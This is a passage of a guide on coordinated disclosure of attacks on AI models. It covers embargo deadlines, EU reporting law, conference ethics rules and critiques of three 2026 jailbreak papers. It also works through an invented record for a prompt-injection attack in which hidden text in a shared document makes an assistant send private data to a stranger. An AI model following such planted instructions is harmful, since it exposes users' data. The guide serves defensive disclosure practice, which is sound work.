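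Ninety days was enough to protect OpenAI's own chatbot. A longer wait might have achieved little more, because the memorisation came from training and OpenAI would probably have needed a new model to remove it. Testing the copy on Azure before day 90 could have found the separate problem there.

The team reported the weakness 50 days after discovering it, and presumably needed some of that time to confirm that the output was real training data. But users are exposed before the report, so a group that worries about rediscovery should count from the day of discovery and send a first notice while it is still checking the details. The danger of rediscovery seems to have been small here. The team noted that nobody had reported the weakness in more than a billion hours of use, though somebody could have noticed it and kept quiet.

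### Good reasons and convenient ones

Active misuse is the strongest reason to publish early, because criminals already know the technique and the embargo mainly keeps it from their victims. Google and Anthropic both aim for seven days in such cases, but the limit can be extended. Project Zero's FAQ lists ten deadline extensions in 2,103 cases. Four of them were for exploited flaws with a seven-day limit, and those four took between 23 and 101 days.

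If the technique is already public, there is less to gain from waiting. The group should check that the public version works on the product in question, since a general description of prompt injection doesn't tell an attacker how to get past a particular vendor's filter. News that another research team has the same result is harder to assess, because it is evidence of rediscovery but also makes the group want to publish first. The log should record both the evidence and the competition.

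A fix that needs retraining can justify a longer wait if the vendor commits to a date. Project Zero used to grant its 14-day extension only when the developer had promised a fix within those 14 days. It introduced the extension after cases such as one where a monthly update was due two days after the deadline, and publishing on time would have exposed users for almost no benefit. The group should also ask what the vendor can do sooner. Anthropic had new safeguards on Fable 5 about three weeks after the model's release, although it was under exceptional pressure from the government. If a filter already blocks most attempts, the group may not need to wait for the retrained model.

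A finding that affects several vendors usually needs more time, but the slowest vendor shouldn't set the date for everyone. Anthropic aims to notify and support all affected parties before a widespread flaw becomes public, but it doesn't set a number of days. Google Project Zero warns that sharing reports under embargo has led to slower patches and a higher risk of leaks. The group can set one date for all vendors and allow one short extension for those that show progress.

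While people are still at risk, authors and vendors should not shorten or lengthen an embargo to suit a conference date, thesis deadline, bounty payment, journalist's schedule or product launch, because none of these helps users. If the authors expect vendors to need 90 days for a fix, they can report the attack 90 days before a talk. If the fix is late, they can still give the talk without the working details.

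Once every vendor has finished its repairs, researchers can reasonably delay publication from a Friday to the following Tuesday for convenience, but they should record that reason in the log.

### Whether the law sets a deadline

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report some security problems since 11 September 2026. It doesn't set a publication date for researchers, and reporting a flaw to the vendor usually doesn't trigger a legal deadline for the vendor. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that the duty covers severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers actively exploit. A vulnerability qualifies only if there is reliable evidence that someone exploited it without the system owner's permission, so a new flaw that nobody has misused doesn't qualify.

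Once the manufacturer is reasonably certain of the exploitation or incident, it has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), the final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available. These deadlines are for reporting to the authorities and don't require the manufacturer to repair the flaw within 14 days or to tell the public.

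Many AI products may fall outside the Act. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* notes that software people reach only through a browser doesn't count as a product with digital elements under the Act. A phone app does count, and the Act can also cover the servers the app depends on. Open-source software is exempt if nobody makes money from it. This exemption probably applies to some open-weight models, but not to those whose developers use them to sell other services.

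If a group finds signs of misuse, it should send them to the vendor at once and log the date and time. That message may make the vendor "aware" and start its 24 hours. The vendor's lawyers will have to decide whether it does, but the log at least lets the group prove when the evidence arrived.

### The invented example by day count

In the invented example, the university group reports the hidden-text attack to vendors A, B and C and to the open-weight model's developer on day 0. The table applies the published rules for software bugs to this case, although the group is not required to follow any of them.

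| Day | Published rule | What it would mean in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Anthropic, for reports from January 2027: involve a coordinator if there is no reply | Vendor C hasn't answered, so the group contacts CERT/CC |
| 30 | Anthropic: publish high and critical flaws. Project Zero, from January 2028: publish everything | Vendor A has added a filter, but B is still working |
| 45 | Anthropic: publish all other flaws | The group's proposed date |
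| 59 | Anthropic: the 45-day limit plus a 14-day extension | The latest date for a vendor that shows progress |
| 60 | Project Zero, from February 2027 | One day after the group's latest date |
| 90 | Project Zero at present | Users of A's repaired product gain little from the extra month |
| None | OpenAI: usually after the vendor consents | Vendor C's silence could be a ground for publishing without consent |

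The invented flaw exposes private data, which makes it serious enough for Anthropic's 30-day limit. However, four parties are affected, which is a reason to allow more time. A 90-day wait would be hard to defend, because hiding instructions in a document is a well-known idea that an attacker could easily try, and waiting can't repair existing copies of the open-weight model. Day 45 is a reasonable compromise, and the group can issue a general warning earlier if users can protect themselves.

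The group should ask CERT/CC which day it counts from. If CERT/CC starts its 45 days when it receives the case on day 15, its publication date would be day 60, and the two need to agree on one date before either publishes.

### Recording the date and its changes

The first log entry about timing should give both the calendar date and the number of days. Like every entry that records a decision, it should also give the reasons and the rejected alternative. Each later change gets its own entry. The entries below continue the invented example.

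| Entry made | Publication date | Cause and evidence | Requested by | Decided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Day 45 | Serious and easy to rediscover, but four parties need time; rejected day 90. Would publish sooner on evidence of misuse | Group | Lead researcher |
| Day 15 | Day 45, unchanged | No reply from vendor C after three messages; case sent to CERT/CC | Group | Lead researcher |
| Day 41 | Day 59 | Vendor B needs to retrain its model and has promised in writing to release it by day 55; early test results attached | Vendor B | Lead researcher, after asking A and CERT/CC |
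| Day 56 | Day 59, unchanged | B's new version is out and the group has retested it; C still silent | None | Lead researcher |

The entry for day 15 is useful even though the date didn't move, because it shows that the group considered C's silence and kept to its plan. The entry for day 41 records which vendor asked for more time. If it read only "extended for coordination", a reader couldn't tell whether B or the group needed the delay.

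The log should also identify the version of any policy the group relies on. For example, a critical flaw that Anthropic reports on 31 December 2026 has a 90-day deadline of 31 March 2027, but one it reports the next day has a 30-day deadline of 31 January.

Project Zero has made part of its log public. Under a trial that Willis (2025) announced, the team names the vendor, product, report date and deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without technical details. For example, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a flaw in Apple's macOS reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. The 2025 edition of the log also has a column for requests for extra time. Anyone can therefore see when a deadline has passed. An AI research group could publish similar entries, leaving out the product's name if naming it would direct attackers to an easy target.

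Anthropic's overdue reports show why a missed date needs an entry. In June 2026 VulnCheck counted ten findings that were still unpublished after Anthropic's 90-day deadline. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity reports were overdue and gave the maintainers another 30 days, but its announcement didn't explain why it had missed the original dates. There may have been good reasons, such as maintainers needing more time. A group that misses its own date should record the cause that day and tell the vendors the new date, even if the cause is only that nobody was tracking the deadline.

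## The public disclosure statement and what papers contain

Most readers of an attack paper see the group's disclosure statement but never its log. The statement may be a paragraph in the ethics section or a few lines at the end of a blog post. The log can hold whatever the group may need later, including rejected options, private messages and the names of vendors that haven't fixed their products. The public statement leaves most of this out, but it should still let an outsider check how the group behaved.

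The public disclosure statement needs to list the vendors and coordinators the research group told, with the date and channel for each. A vendor can check the date against its own inbox, and the channel helps readers judge whether the message was likely to reach an engineer. The group should also report what each vendor did in response, because "the vendor responded" can describe anything from an automatic acknowledgement to a tested fix. Readers also need to know what the group withheld and why it published when it did.

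Some details should stay private, such as the names of a vendor's staff. If naming a vendor would endanger its customers before the flaw is fixed, the group can write that it told one further company, then add the name in a dated note after the fix. An NDA may prevent the group from describing a vendor's reply. If the terms allow, the group should say that a contract limits what it can disclose, because readers will otherwise assume the account is complete.

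### When "we informed the vendors" is true

The sentence "We informed the vendors before publication" doesn't give the number of vendors, the content of the messages or the length of the wait, so a reader can't distinguish careful conduct from a token gesture. A group could write it after sending full reports to six companies and waiting 90 days, or after testing six companies' models and sending two of the companies a link to the finished paper the night before it came out.

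Rivasseau's account of reporting one jailbreak to three companies in 2026 has enough detail for a better version:

> On 20 May 2026, we reported the jailbreak to OpenAI through its content form and sent Google two reports through Gemini's feedback tool. OpenAI's support staff replied within days, but we received no reply from Google. We emailed Anthropic's user-safety address in April and again on 20 May and did not get a useful answer. A researcher at Anthropic later assured us that the report would reach the relevant teams. We will release the code once it no longer works and mitigations are in place.

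Each company can confirm or dispute its part of this. One more sentence, giving the reason for publishing in September, would complete it.

The longer version also makes the reporting look less thorough, because it exposes the undated email and the choice of a feedback tool. Authors therefore have a reason to prefer the vague sentence, so it makes sense for reviewers to ask for more detail. If a coordinator such as CERT/CC handled the case, the authors can cite its public notice, which gives readers a source the authors didn't write.

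### How often papers report disclosure

In April 2025, Lent and colleagues published a study of how papers on the security of language-processing models deal with ethics. They searched the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research in that field, for "security" combined with terms such as "adversarial" and "backdoor". They left out "attack" and "defense" to avoid influencing the results. This gave them 80 peer-reviewed papers, 60 from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024.

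The team looked for any mention of coordinated disclosure in each paper's introduction, conclusion, ethics and limitations sections, and footnotes. If they found none, they searched the whole text for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company". They coded the paper as "No" if that search also found nothing.

None of the 80 papers openly declared coordinated disclosure, and 41 didn't discuss ethics. About 37% mentioned that somebody could misuse the work. For 36%, readers had no usable code because the authors had published none, the link was broken or the repository was empty. Authors disagreed about whether such research carries any risk, and those who claimed theirs carried none were more often presenting a defence.

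None of the 80 papers declared a disclosure, but some teams may have had no duty to make one, and others may have told a vendor without mentioning it in the paper. Many tested small models they had trained themselves, which have no vendor to notify, or older models such as BERT. Lent and colleagues reply that Google and Meta still distribute official versions of some of those older models, and that papers on newer commercial models, such as OpenAI's, didn't clearly report disclosure either. The coders could also have missed a sentence like "we informed the vendors" in an appendix, because their search words didn't include "notify", "inform" or "report".

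Lent and colleagues estimate that the main ACL venues published about 200 relevant papers, and their sample of 80 includes 70 of these. Even if the 80 papers were a random sample, the true share declaring disclosure could be as high as about 5%. The sample ends in 2024 and leaves out the security conferences, where habits may differ. The study is still strong evidence that readers of these papers usually couldn't find out whether anyone had warned a vendor.

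Lent and colleagues advise researchers to contact affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and to state clearly in the paper that they did so. As a good example, they cite the 2024 extraction paper by Carlini and colleagues, who wrote that they had told OpenAI and published only after the company had responded. The advice predates the shorter deadlines that Project Zero and Anthropic announced in November 2026. A group that gives 45 days' notice can defend that choice if it states the notice period and the reason for it.

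For an open-weight model, they recommend making a best effort to alert the developer or the platform that hosts the files. A small developer may have no reporting channel, so they suggest emailing the people who wrote the model's paper or opening an issue on the model's page. Issues are often public, so only the short first notice belongs there.

If researchers can't complete coordinated disclosure, Lent and colleagues want them to try contacting other affected parties, decide whether publication is still appropriate and explain their reasoning in the paper. They also want authors to release their code or explain why they haven't, and to ask whether to publish at all if they judge the code too risky to release. That is a fair question, but the answer will often be yes, since a description without code can still warn users.

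Following this advice takes more work as experiments grow. Reviewers in this field like to see results on many models. Software can run most of the additional tests, but somebody still has to write to each additional vendor and follow up. Lent and colleagues doubt that researchers can automate that correspondence. A group should therefore count the vendors it would have to notify before deciding how many models to test.

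### What the conferences require

The 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, has a rule on notifying vendors. A paper that identifies a vulnerability in a deployed system must describe in detail the steps its authors have taken or plan to take. The organisers strongly recommend that authors tell vendors before submitting. Authors who haven't must explain why, give their plan, and tell the vendors by the rebuttal deadline, when answers to the reviewers' questions are due. The chairs allow more time only in exceptional cases.

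Reviewers for the symposium can treat a failure to notify as a reason for rejection. They can also flag a paper for a research ethics committee, drawn from the programme committee, which may suggest that the chairs reject it. Accepted papers appear with a short public review that lists the committee's remaining concerns, which could include a weak disclosure. Authors can publish a reply.

The rule doesn't guarantee vendors a set number of days before publication. Authors may post a preprint while the paper is under review, and the symposium publishes accepted papers as soon as it has the final version, which is due within a month of acceptance. It is unclear whether a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text counts as a vulnerability under the rule. Authors who think it doesn't should give that reason in the paper, so that reviewers can disagree.

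The USENIX Security Symposium, another leading security conference, has relaxed its ethics rules. According to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025), it required every 2026 submission to include an ethics analysis based on stakeholders, the people and groups the research could affect. In its preliminary call for 2027, USENIX strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. The call does not require authors to notify vendors or to describe any notification they made.

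USENIX reviewers still assess the ethics of every paper, and the committee can reject a paper on ethical grounds or ask its authors for more information. The organisers expect most papers to use established methods that need little ethical analysis, which would leave more time for papers with new or substantial risks. Letting authors skip the appendix makes sense if it reduces empty statements. But an attack on a widely used AI product can easily carry a substantial risk, and without the appendix, reviewers may lack the facts they need to recognise it.

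USENIX is much stricter about withheld material. Every submission needs an open science appendix that lists the code, data and other artifacts behind the paper and explains why authors can't provide any that are missing. The organisers accept "adversarial risk" as a reason to withhold an artifact from the public, but they want authors to show it to the reviewers in confidence if possible. Under the *Ethics and open science policy* for an earlier edition of USENIX Security, authors who didn't share their artifacts publicly and permanently faced immediate rejection.

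An author could satisfy USENIX by explaining why the prompts are private, without mentioning any vendor. The IEEE symposium requires authors to describe how they handled vendor notification but only encourages them to provide artifacts. A group that follows both sets of rules will cover most of what a good statement needs, wherever it submits the paper.

The USENIX calendar also allows a long notice period. Authors who submitted by the first deadline, 25 August 2026, must deliver the final paper by 14 January 2027, 142 days later. They can also ask for an embargo until the symposium opens on 11 August. Authors who told vendors by the day they submitted could give them 90 days' notice without delaying the paper, as long as nobody posted a preprint before the 90 days ended.

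The machine-learning conferences rely more on general principles. ICLR describes its code of ethics as a set of principles that people shouldn't treat as prescriptive. For its 2027 conference, ICLR requires a statement on authors' use of AI but only recommends an ethics statement, as it did for 2026. Authors can leave out the ethics statement, and with it any account of whom they told about the attack.

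NeurIPS uses specialist ethics reviewers, and for its 2026 conference it asked volunteers to review up to five papers each (NeurIPS, 2026). ICML, another large machine-learning conference, adapted its *Research Ethics* from the NeurIPS code and expects authors to discuss the risks of their work and include "a rationale of their decisions". The rationale could cover a decision not to notify a vendor, but only if the authors or a reviewer think to raise it. A group submitting to NeurIPS should check the conference's current rules for anything more specific.

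Reviewers can judge whether an account of disclosure is complete and plausible, but they can hardly verify it. Authors submit to both security conferences anonymously, and the IEEE symposium tells them to leave out full CVE numbers because these could reveal their identities. Reviewers also have to keep the paper confidential, so they can't simply ask the vendor. The chairs, who know the authors' names, could ask to see a dated acknowledgement from the vendor, so a group should keep one ready. It should also restore any identifiers it left out when it prepares the final version of its statement.

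Confidentiality creates a further problem if a reviewer works for an affected vendor. Lent and colleagues cite a dilemma from Kohno and colleagues (2023), in which a company's researcher reviews an anonymous paper and finds that it reveals a severe flaw in the company's own software. Telling the company would protect its users but break the promise of confidentiality to the authors. This could easily happen, since the IEEE symposium's committee for 2027 includes people from Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research. If authors notify vendors before submitting, the reviewer doesn't have to make that choice.

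### Three statements from 2026

Three papers from 2026 show how much ethics statements vary. *ADVERSA*, by the independent researcher Harry Owiredu-Ashley, measures how well three commercial models resist jailbreaks over long conversations. *TAO-Attack*, by Xu, Li and colleagues, presents a jailbreak tested mainly on open-weight models. *ALIBI*, by Wu and Nita-Rotaru, examines attacks on AI tools that look for security flaws in code.

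| What a reader may want to know | *ADVERSA* | Xu and colleagues | Wu and Nita-Rotaru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which vendors the authors told | None, as the author openly states | Not mentioned in the ethics statement | Not mentioned in the ethics section |
| Why they told nobody, if so | No new technical vulnerability | No reason given | No reason given |
| What they withheld | Exact prompts and two of the five test objectives | Nothing mentioned | Nothing mentioned |
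| What they released | A model that writes attacks, evaluation code and conversation logs | Code and scripts | A benchmark; attack prompts in an appendix |
| Why they published | To support defensive testing | To help others build stronger defences | A separate paragraph weighing benefits and risks |

Of these authors, only Owiredu-Ashley says directly whether he notified vendors. He writes that he notified nobody because the general strategies were already public and he had found no new technical vulnerability. Readers can check his reasoning against the earlier papers he cites and disagree with it.

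There is good reason to disagree, because a vendor may know a general strategy without knowing that it works on the current version of its model. The jailbreaks succeeded in 4 of 15 conversations, including at least once against each of the three companies' models. The author ran only one conversation for each combination of model and objective, so he couldn't have given the vendors a reliable success rate. Still, they could have used the exact prompts, and sending those privately would have taken little time. He discusses this under the heading "Responsible Disclosure", although that term usually implies notifying the vendor.

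Owiredu-Ashley's account of what he withheld is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. He writes that he keeps the successful prompts private but releases the conversation logs, which he describes as containing the prompts. He may have removed the prompts before release, but he doesn't say so. He also announces the release of the model that generated them. Anyone who can run that model may be able to produce similar prompts, so withholding the originals protects less than the statement suggests. He expects people to use the tools mainly for defence, but he doesn't explain why the prompts are too risky to release and the model isn't.

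In their three-sentence ethics statement, Xu and colleagues write that they followed the ICLR code, aim to expose weaknesses so that others can build better defences, and "have taken care to present our findings responsibly". They don't mention notifying a vendor, withholding anything or choosing a publication date. The next section of the paper links to the full code.

They may well have taken care, but a reader can't identify anything they did differently as a result. Citing the code of ethics doesn't help much, because ICLR presents the code as general guidance. The authors could have made a reasonable case for publishing. Some of their target models date from 2023, and a private warning can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. But they also tried the attack on two of OpenAI's hosted models, so readers will want to know whether they told OpenAI before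 releasing the code.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru give the best reasons for publishing. They name the people who should benefit and acknowledge that their findings could help attackers evade security checks. They used only public code with known flaws that the maintainers had already fixed, and they tested several defences. They explain in a paragraph headed "Decision to publish" that people increasingly rely on these detection tools, but few researchers have studied this weakness.

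Their results support the decision more strongly than that paragraph does. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on each of the four tools, but fewer than 3% succeeded against the best defence, so developers who read the paper can act on the problem at once. The authors could have included both figures in the statement, since a tested defence is one of the better reasons to publish an attack.

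The main gap is that Wu and Nita-Rotaru's ethics section doesn't mention whether they contacted the developers of the four tools, although they call responsible disclosure an important consideration. Using repaired flaws protects the owners of the sample code, but that is separate from notifying the tools' developers. They also write that they ran the experiments "entirely offline", although two of the tools depend on OpenAI's GPT-4o models, which run on a company's servers. Perhaps they meant that they didn't touch any live software project. Their list of stakeholders leaves out the people who would run software containing a flaw the tools missed.

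Under the IEEE symposium's rules, reviewers could ask all three sets of authors for more detail. Each paper would need only a short addition. Owiredu-Ashley, for instance, could have written: "We did not notify Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, because the strategies were already public and we ran too few conversations to estimate a success rate." He would also need to say whether the released logs contain the prompts and why he considered the attack-writing model safe to share.

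## A complete disclosure record, worked through

This record belongs to the invented university group that found the hidden-text attack. Every date, count and reply in it is invented, and events differ from those in the earlier timetable, which ended with publication on day 59. Day 0 is 5 May 2026. Google's Project Zero and Anthropic still allowed vendors 90 days at that time, and the group uses the same period as its starting point.

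The finding affects four products, so the group keeps one record with a separate message log for each vendor. CERT/CC's *Case and Bug Tracking* warns that reports and bugs don't match one to one, and that a case with several parties becomes more like a project than a ticket.

### The record on day 0

A group can copy the left column and replace the right with its own entries. A real record would use people's names where this one gives roles. If the group can't fill in a field, it writes "unknown" so that readers know it didn't overlook the field. Longpre and colleagues report that security researchers who tried early versions of FLARE-AI noticed some questions lacked that option.

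| Field | Entry in the invented record |
|---|---|
| Number, date and writer | 2026-03, opened on 5 May 2026 by the lead researcher |
| Finding | Text hidden in a shared document can make an AI assistant send a user's private data to a stranger |
| Tests | Versions, settings and session dates are in technical file T1. We used our own accounts and dummy data. An attempt succeeds only if the data arrive |
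| Results | Vendor A: 12 of 40. Vendor B: 7 of 40. Vendor C: 5 of 40. Open-weight model: 18 of 40 |
| Severity | High if the assistant can read mail and send messages (tested). Low if it sees only the shared document (not tested). Two members rated it separately and agreed |
| Public knowledge and misuse | The general idea is public. A search on 4 May found no match for our wording and no sign of misuse |
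| Options considered | Publish everything now; report privately and publish on day 45; report privately and publish on day 90; never publish |
| Decision and reasons | Report privately and publish on day 90, because four developers need time to repair their products or warn users |
| Release of each item | Nothing public yet. Each vendor gets the method, its own results and the smallest working demonstration |
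| Parties notified | A, B, C and the open-weight developer, all on 5 May through their security contacts |
| Terms accepted | B's programme rules, which restrict publication (copy saved). No NDA |
| Test for a fix | Proposed to all vendors: at most 2 successes in 40 attempts with the original settings |
| Dissent | The second researcher prefers day 45, because attackers could easily find the flaw and waiting can't repair copies of the open-weight model |
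| Approver and interests | Head of the university's research security office, who is not an author. The lead researcher could receive a bounty from A |
| Conditions for reopening | Signs of misuse; the technique appears in public; someone else reports it independently; a vendor refuses to act or asks for more time; a retest gives an unexpected result |

The second researcher has a strong case. Embargoes with many parties fail more often, and CERT/CC counts unknown downstream companies as another reason to keep an embargo short. Any popular open-weight model has such companies. The objection stays in the record even though it was overruled, because later events may prove it right.

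The conditions for reopening need to be events that somebody can notice. If there is evidence of exploitation, CERT/CC advises ending the embargo immediately and publishing whatever guidance exists. A second report of the same flaw needs checking first, because once a coordinator starts forwarding the group's own report, it could easily be mistaken for a new one.

### Entries as events arrive

CERT/CC doesn't offer its guide as a standard and notes that unforeseeable events can disrupt even a plan everyone supports. So each entry includes an alternative that a sensible group could have chosen.

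> As of day 8 (13 May), Vendor C hasn't answered any of three messages sent to three different contacts. We asked a coordinator to take the case and keep to day 90. We decided against trying C on our own until day 30.

Waiting until day 30 would have meant that fewer people knew about the flaw. But C's users were exposed, and the group had no reason to think a fourth message would work. The coordinator accepted the case on day 12 and agreed to the date.

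> On day 9 (14 May), vendor B replied that the report is "out of scope". We asked whether another team will repair the flaw and whether B's confidentiality rules still apply. The answer is due on day 16. We considered publishing about B now but decided against it.

B answered on day 16 that it didn't plan to fix the flaw and that its rules didn't cover reports it had rejected. According to CERT/CC, a vendor that reviews a report and declines to act effectively ends the reporter's obligation to coordinate with it. CERT/CC also tells vendors to treat an out-of-scope report as in scope if they can fix the flaw, and the group sent B that advice.

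The group no longer had to wait for B before publishing, but A was still working on a repair. A reasonable alternative was to tell B's customers on day 16 to disconnect their assistants from private mail. This would have protected some of them two weeks earlier than the general warning did, but it might have drawn attackers to a product that nobody was going to repair.

> **Day 30, 4 June** The open-weight developer can't recall downloaded copies, so it can only publish advice. It will do so today, and the advice will include a setting that blocks outgoing messages after the assistant reads a stranger's document. When we tested the setting, the attack failed in all 40 attempts. We are also posting a general warning. The method, the code, the hidden text and the names of A, B and C are still under embargo. We decided against holding the advice until A has a fix.

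CERT/CC considers an embargo effectively over once information about the flaw becomes public, so the entry has to specify what the parties are still keeping private. Holding back the advice would have given A's users 11 more days of relative obscurity, but it would have left people who run the open-weight model without a ready-to-use defence.

> Day 43, 17 June. Vendor A released a fix on day 41. We retested with the original settings, and the attack succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts, down from 12. This is within the limit we agreed with A. We will describe the flaw as "reduced", not "fixed". A's business customers can stay on the old version until day 80, so we will still publish on day 90. We considered publishing on day 55 and rejected it. The second researcher dissents, because vendors B and C are not working on a fix and their users gain little from the wait.

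The 95% interval for the new rate is about 0.4% to 13%, well below the original 18% to 45%, so the fix clearly helped. But if a thousand assistants each read the document once, a rate of 2.5% would still mean about 25 leaks, compared with 300 before. The agreed limit was also lenient, since a product with a true rate of 10% would pass it about 22% of the time.

The group could also reasonably have asked A for further work and another retest. The argument about publishing on day 55 depends on how many of A's customers were still using the old version, and the group should have asked A for that figure.

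> Day 85, 29 July. The coordinator hasn't reached C either. We sent the final paper to all four vendors. We considered giving C another extension but decided against it.

CERT/CC treats a vendor as non-responsive after at least two weeks of silence if an agreed date has passed or, where no date was agreed, if six weeks have passed since the vendor's last response. C never responded, so there is no last response to count from. The group can still follow CERT/CC's advice to send a courtesy copy a few days before publishing. CERT/CC has found that hard-to-reach vendors often become easier to reach after somebody publishes without them.

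On day 90, 3 August, the group publishes the paper, describing the method but withholding the code. The entry lists a choice for each item.

| Item | Choice on day 90 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the flaw | Public since day 30 | Users can change a setting |
| Method | Public, without the details that made the wording effective | A colleague with an AI coding agent failed to rebuild the attack from the draft in two days |
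| Code | Withheld; vetted researchers can apply | It would make large-scale abuse cheap while B and C remain unrepaired |
| Exact hidden text | Withheld; vetted researchers can apply | It still works on at least three products |
| Outputs | One example, with dummy data | Readers need to see that the leak is real |
| Product names | All four public | Customers of B and C have no other warning |
| Success rates | Public, with all the counts | Readers can judge the remaining risk |
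| Defence | Public | It needs no secret details |

Naming B and C is the most debatable choice because it directs attackers to two products that have not been fixed. The group could have named only A and the open-weight model, whose developers had acted. It decided that customers who can disconnect their mail should know they need to, and the approver agreed. The second researcher disagreed about naming C, whose developer may never have read the report.

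The entry ends with a review date for the code and hidden text, 3 February 2027. The group will reconsider sooner if B or C fixes its product or if someone publishes an equivalent attack.

### Storing the record

The group keeps two files. The decision log holds the fields and entries above, plus the messages with any exploit details removed. The technical file holds the code, hidden text, raw outputs and full test settings. The log refers to the technical file only by its label, T1, so the group can show the log to a reviewer without handing over a working attack.

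CERT/CC's *Operational Security* recommends giving sensitive information only to people who need it for their work, and to as few of them as possible. In the invented group, the approver and all the authors can read the log, but only the two people who run the tests can open T1. The group logs each new grant of access and who approved it.

CERT/CC also recommends marking documents with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that specify how widely a recipient may share a document. It suggests TLP:AMBER for most cases before publication, which lets recipients share the document with people in their organisation and its clients who need it. Stricter labels can keep information from people who need it. Someone at vendor A who receives a TLP:RED report may not be allowed to show it to the engineers who would repair the flaw, and TLP:AMBER+STRICT would stop the open-weight developer from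 warning companies that build on its model.

Files in a disclosure case can harm the systems that store them. CERT/CC has seen attachments to reports about image flaws cause trouble for webmail and ticketing systems that automatically made thumbnails of them. The invented attack poses a similar danger because an AI assistant searching the university's shared drive could read the test document and follow the instructions hidden in it. The group should encrypt T1 and keep it on a machine that no assistant can access. It should also warn vendors before sending a demonstration, since their staff may use assistants to summarise incoming reports.

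Email is a poor place to keep the log. CERT/CC's *Create Secure Channels for Reporting* notes that email is insecure by default and works badly for handling several cases at once. Encryption helps protect messages in transit, but recipients often decrypt a message and then post it as plain text in their own tracking system. A small group can keep the log in a private tracker or an access-controlled folder, and use a shared contact address so that replies still arrive after a student graduates. If another company hosts the tracker, the group should first check the university's rules on confidential data.

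When somebody leaves, the group should remove their access the same day. An earlier edition of CERT/CC's guide recommends creating a new encryption key whenever a member leaves, so that they can't read later messages with an old copy of the key.

When the group revises a severity rating or any other entry, it keeps the old one and marks it as superseded. Anthropic does something similar in its public ledger of software flaws found by Claude. According to *About this dashboard* (2026), the company strikes through an advisory number published in error but leaves it visible, and shows a revised severity next to the original. Three of the ledger's totals fell between the October and November updates, and the company explains on the page that it had found duplicates and stopped counting them. Without that note, a reader might have suspected it of hiding something.

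CERT/CC's page on operational security sets no retention period, so the group has to choose one. Keeping the log for ten years after publication is a sensible starting point, because disputes can arise late and the file is small. The technical file is more dangerous to keep, so the group can review it every year and delete it after five years. The group shouldn't delete it as soon as the paper appears, because the exact test can't be repeated without it. University rules or the law may require a longer period, and the group should suspend deletion if it expects a legal dispute. The group should record in the log when it deleted the technical file and who approved the deletion.

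### What a hash proves

A group that expects someone to question its dates can publish a cryptographic hash of the record. Anyone who later receives the record can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one. Robert Hooke did something similar in the seventeenth century when he published his law of springs as an anagram and revealed the solution later.

Anthropic's ledger uses the SHA-3-512 hash function. The company writes the details of each finding into a document in a fixed order with no optional spaces, because even one extra space would change the hash. The document includes a separate hash of the working demonstration. The invented group can do the same by adding the hash of T1 to its log before sealing it. A reviewer can then check the log without seeing the attack, and a vetted researcher who receives T1 can confirm that it is the original.

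A matching hash shows that the text hasn't changed since somebody published the hash. The date is only as reliable as whoever supplied it. Anthropic warns that the "date committed" in its ledger comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. A group that wants stronger evidence needs a date from someone else. *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001) describes a service in which a trusted third party certifies that data existed before a particular time. The service needs only the hash, so the record stays private. A public blockchain can also timestamp the hash, without a trusted party.

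The hash doesn't show that the record is true or complete. If the group invented its test results on day 0, the hash would still match the record. A dishonest group could also seal two records, one choosing day 45 and the other day 90, and later reveal whichever looked wiser. Anthropic's rule of never removing a hash makes this harder, because readers can see how many entries remain unopened. A group with only a few findings can number its hashes and publish them all in one place.

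Hashes of short entries can also leak information. Someone who suspects that an entry reads "Vendor B, high" can hash that phrase and compare the result. Adding a long random string to the record before hashing prevents this, as long as the group keeps the string to itself.

### Ten questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can put these questions to any disclosure record. The right-hand column gives the signs of a poor one.

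| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| 1. Did the group write down its reasons before it acted? | Reasons dated after publication, or every entry written on the same day |
| 2. Could another team repeat the tests? | No model version, settings or number of attempts |
| 3. What evidence supports the severity rating? | A score or band with no explanation |
| 4. What was the best rejected option, and why did it lose? | No rejected option, or only absurd ones |
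| 5. Who could have protected users, and did the group tell them? | Notices only to vendors that pay |
| 6. What exactly did the group withhold? | "Sensitive details omitted", with no list |
| 7. Who benefited from the publication date? | The date matches a conference and the log gives no other reason |
| 8. Did anyone object, and what answer did they get? | A hard decision with no trace of an argument |
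| 9. Who approved the decision, and what did they stand to gain? | The first author approved it alone |
| 10. What would reopen the decision, and has anyone checked? | No conditions, or a review date that passed without an entry |

None of these signs proves misconduct. An emergency can explain entries marked as late, and three colleagues can honestly agree on everything. A serious rating with no evidence behind it is much harder to excuse, because the group must have had some reason for choosing it. The reviewer can also pick two log entries at random and ask for the original messages, which takes a few minutes and would expose a log written from memory.

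The invented record is fairly good, but it has gaps. Under question 2, the group retested A's product only with the original wording. Under question 3, nobody tested the setup that the group rated low. The most serious gap is under question 5, where the group never asked the open-weight developer to forward its advice to companies that build on the model. A reviewer should ask the group to fill these gaps with new, dated entries and leave the old ones unchanged.

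### A short form for low-risk findings

Most findings don't need a record this detailed. Longpre and colleagues surveyed reporting systems including OpenAI's Bugcrowd form, which has 7 fields, and MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems, which has 53. They note that more detail speeds up triage but makes people less likely to submit a report. The same trade-off applies inside a research group, where members may stop keeping records if each one takes a day.

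The short form suits a finding that can't expose anyone's data, gives an attacker nothing useful and relies on a technique that is already public. It needs the date and writer, the finding, the version and counts, the reason for the low rating, the people told, the release decision with one rejected alternative, and the event that would trigger a full record. The example below uses the short form for a second invented finding.

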